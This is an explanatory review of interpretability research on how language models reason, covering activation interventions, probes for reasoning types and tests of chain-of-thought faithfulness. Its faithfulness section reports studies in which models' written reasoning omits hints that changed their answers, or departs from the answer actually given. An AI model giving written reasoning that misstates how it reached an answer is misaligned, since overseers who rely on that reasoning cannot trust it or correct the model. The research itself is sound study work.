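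A model can have part of the mechanism before it answers well. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel copied activations between prompts with different numbers of examples, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Prompts without examples don't show which pattern to follow, so a low score on them is not a failure of reasoning. The improvement suggests that the model could already apply a pattern once it had one.

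In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, answers a two-step question. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have reproduced the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

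To test whether the model identified Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of it with components that are easier to interpret. They used the copy to form a hypothesis, then tested it on the original. When they suppressed the activity associated with Texas and added activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This change would not be expected if the model only went straight from Dallas to Austin. But they also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one, so the model was using both an inference and a shortcut.

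### Looking for three kinds of reasoning

If deduction, induction and abduction are separate abilities, they might leave different traces in a network. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) tests this idea. Linear probes identified which of the three forms a question required from a model's activations with perfect accuracy, but the questions for each form came from different datasets, and the probes had apparently learned to recognise the format. Once the researchers removed the effect of format, the probes did no better than chance. Changing the activations had no effect specific to any one form. The paper concludes that the model, which answered 86% of the questions correctly, probably used much the same strategy for all three.

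This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. If each dataset contained only one form of reasoning, removing everything that distinguished the datasets would also have removed anything that distinguished the forms. The failed interventions are better evidence for a common strategy, but they may have missed mechanisms that a linear method cannot detect.

*Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. It derives a separate activation vector for each form of reasoning and adds it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as they answer. Vectors that also drew on the other forms gave the best results. However, the paper uses a different dataset for each form, with ART for abduction, and scores induction by how closely the wording matches a reference answer. A vector could therefore help a model by making its answers fit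 the format of one dataset.

Salimi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that future research still needed to compare the circuits for deduction, induction and abduction. They want to know whether abduction reuses the components of the other two or has its own. UniADILR would be a better starting point for this comparison than three unrelated datasets, because it builds all three forms from the same kinds of sentences.

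### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations. But a model can work out an intermediate step without writing it down, as Claude did with Texas, so it may also settle on an answer before it writes its reasons. In a summary of its research on Claude, Anthropic raised the possibility that a written explanation is sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion the model had already reached. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer.

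Checking each step for validity, as Saparov and He did with PrOntoQA, is not a test of faithfulness. A model can write a perfect proof that had no influence on its answer, and it can honestly follow a bad argument to a wrong one. To test faithfulness, an experimenter has to change something and see how the answer responds:

- Cut the chain short and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer is always the same, the later steps probably did not affect it.
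- Change a step and let the model continue. If "Anne is nice" becomes "Anne is not nice" and the model still concludes that Anne is smart, it may have ignored the step. It may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, so the experimenter has to read what follows.
- Add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the chain never mentions it, the chain has left out a cause of the answer.

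*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention hints in their written reasoning. When a hint had changed the answer to a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were incomplete, but the steps they did contain may still have affected the answer. It is also easier for a model to leave out a hint that gives away the answer than a long calculation. GPT-4 did far better on StepGame's ten-link questions with a chain of thought than without one, so the written steps must have helped.

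A model's answer can depart from its written steps, as GPT-5.6 Luna's did in the fitting-room murder mystery. A correct answer can also follow from faulty steps by luck. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a comparison task with thousands of facts and three possible answers. It scored 11.3% with a chain of thought, and most of the chains that reached the right answer contained invented facts or errors in logic. In 70.7% of cases, its response was that the question could not be decided. If all its other responses gave one of the three answers, about 39% of those were right, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy that close to guessing would explain why most of its correct answers came with faulty steps.

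*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests the hypothesis that a chain of thought imitates the kinds of reasoning in a model's training data and works only on similar questions. The researchers trained language models from scratch on abstract tasks, then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. They found that chains of thought became unreliable outside the range of the training data.

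Small models trained on a few artificial tasks may not represent large ones. Li and Webb's results lend some support to this objection, because the same kind of network learned to represent a pattern after training on varied data and relied on a shortcut after training on narrower data. Large models are trained on far more varied data, so fewer questions fall outside its range. But nobody knows exactly what that data contains, so the experiment can't be cleanly repeated on a large model. The study shows that a model with a very limited ability to generalise can produce fluent steps, but it doesn't show how limited the largest models are.

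### From one mechanism to a general ability

A successful intervention justifies only the claim that this network's answers to these questions depend on the quantity that was changed. A single counterexample refutes a general claim such as "transformers can only memorise", and the network that finds paths through trees is one. But Brinkmann and colleagues said that their result does not show that transformers have a general ability to reason. The result also gives no reason to think that GPT-5.5 works backwards through Prolog programs in the same way.

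Yang and colleagues also found their three stages in analogies between strings of letters and between words. The heads that mattered for letter strings were often the same as those for ABA and ABB, but the heads for word analogies overlapped with them much less. These results support the idea that the three tasks share a strategy but rely partly on different components.

Networks that do the same task can also use different mechanisms. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained on ABA and ABB had attention heads like those in Yang and colleagues' first stage, but they applied the pattern differently from the large models. A network without attention heads also learned the task, and changing its representation of the pattern switched its answers every time. Finding a mechanism in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network with the same score uses it.

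Published examples are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those. Their results can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes two-step inferences internally, but not how often it does so.

If composition fails on new facts because the upper layers lack a copy of them, letting the layers share parameters should help, and Wang and colleagues found that it did. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks with shared parameters did not always handle new facts as expected, even after grokking. It also reports that grokking and the two-step circuit can each occur without the other. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to identify the procedure a network has learned, even for this one task.
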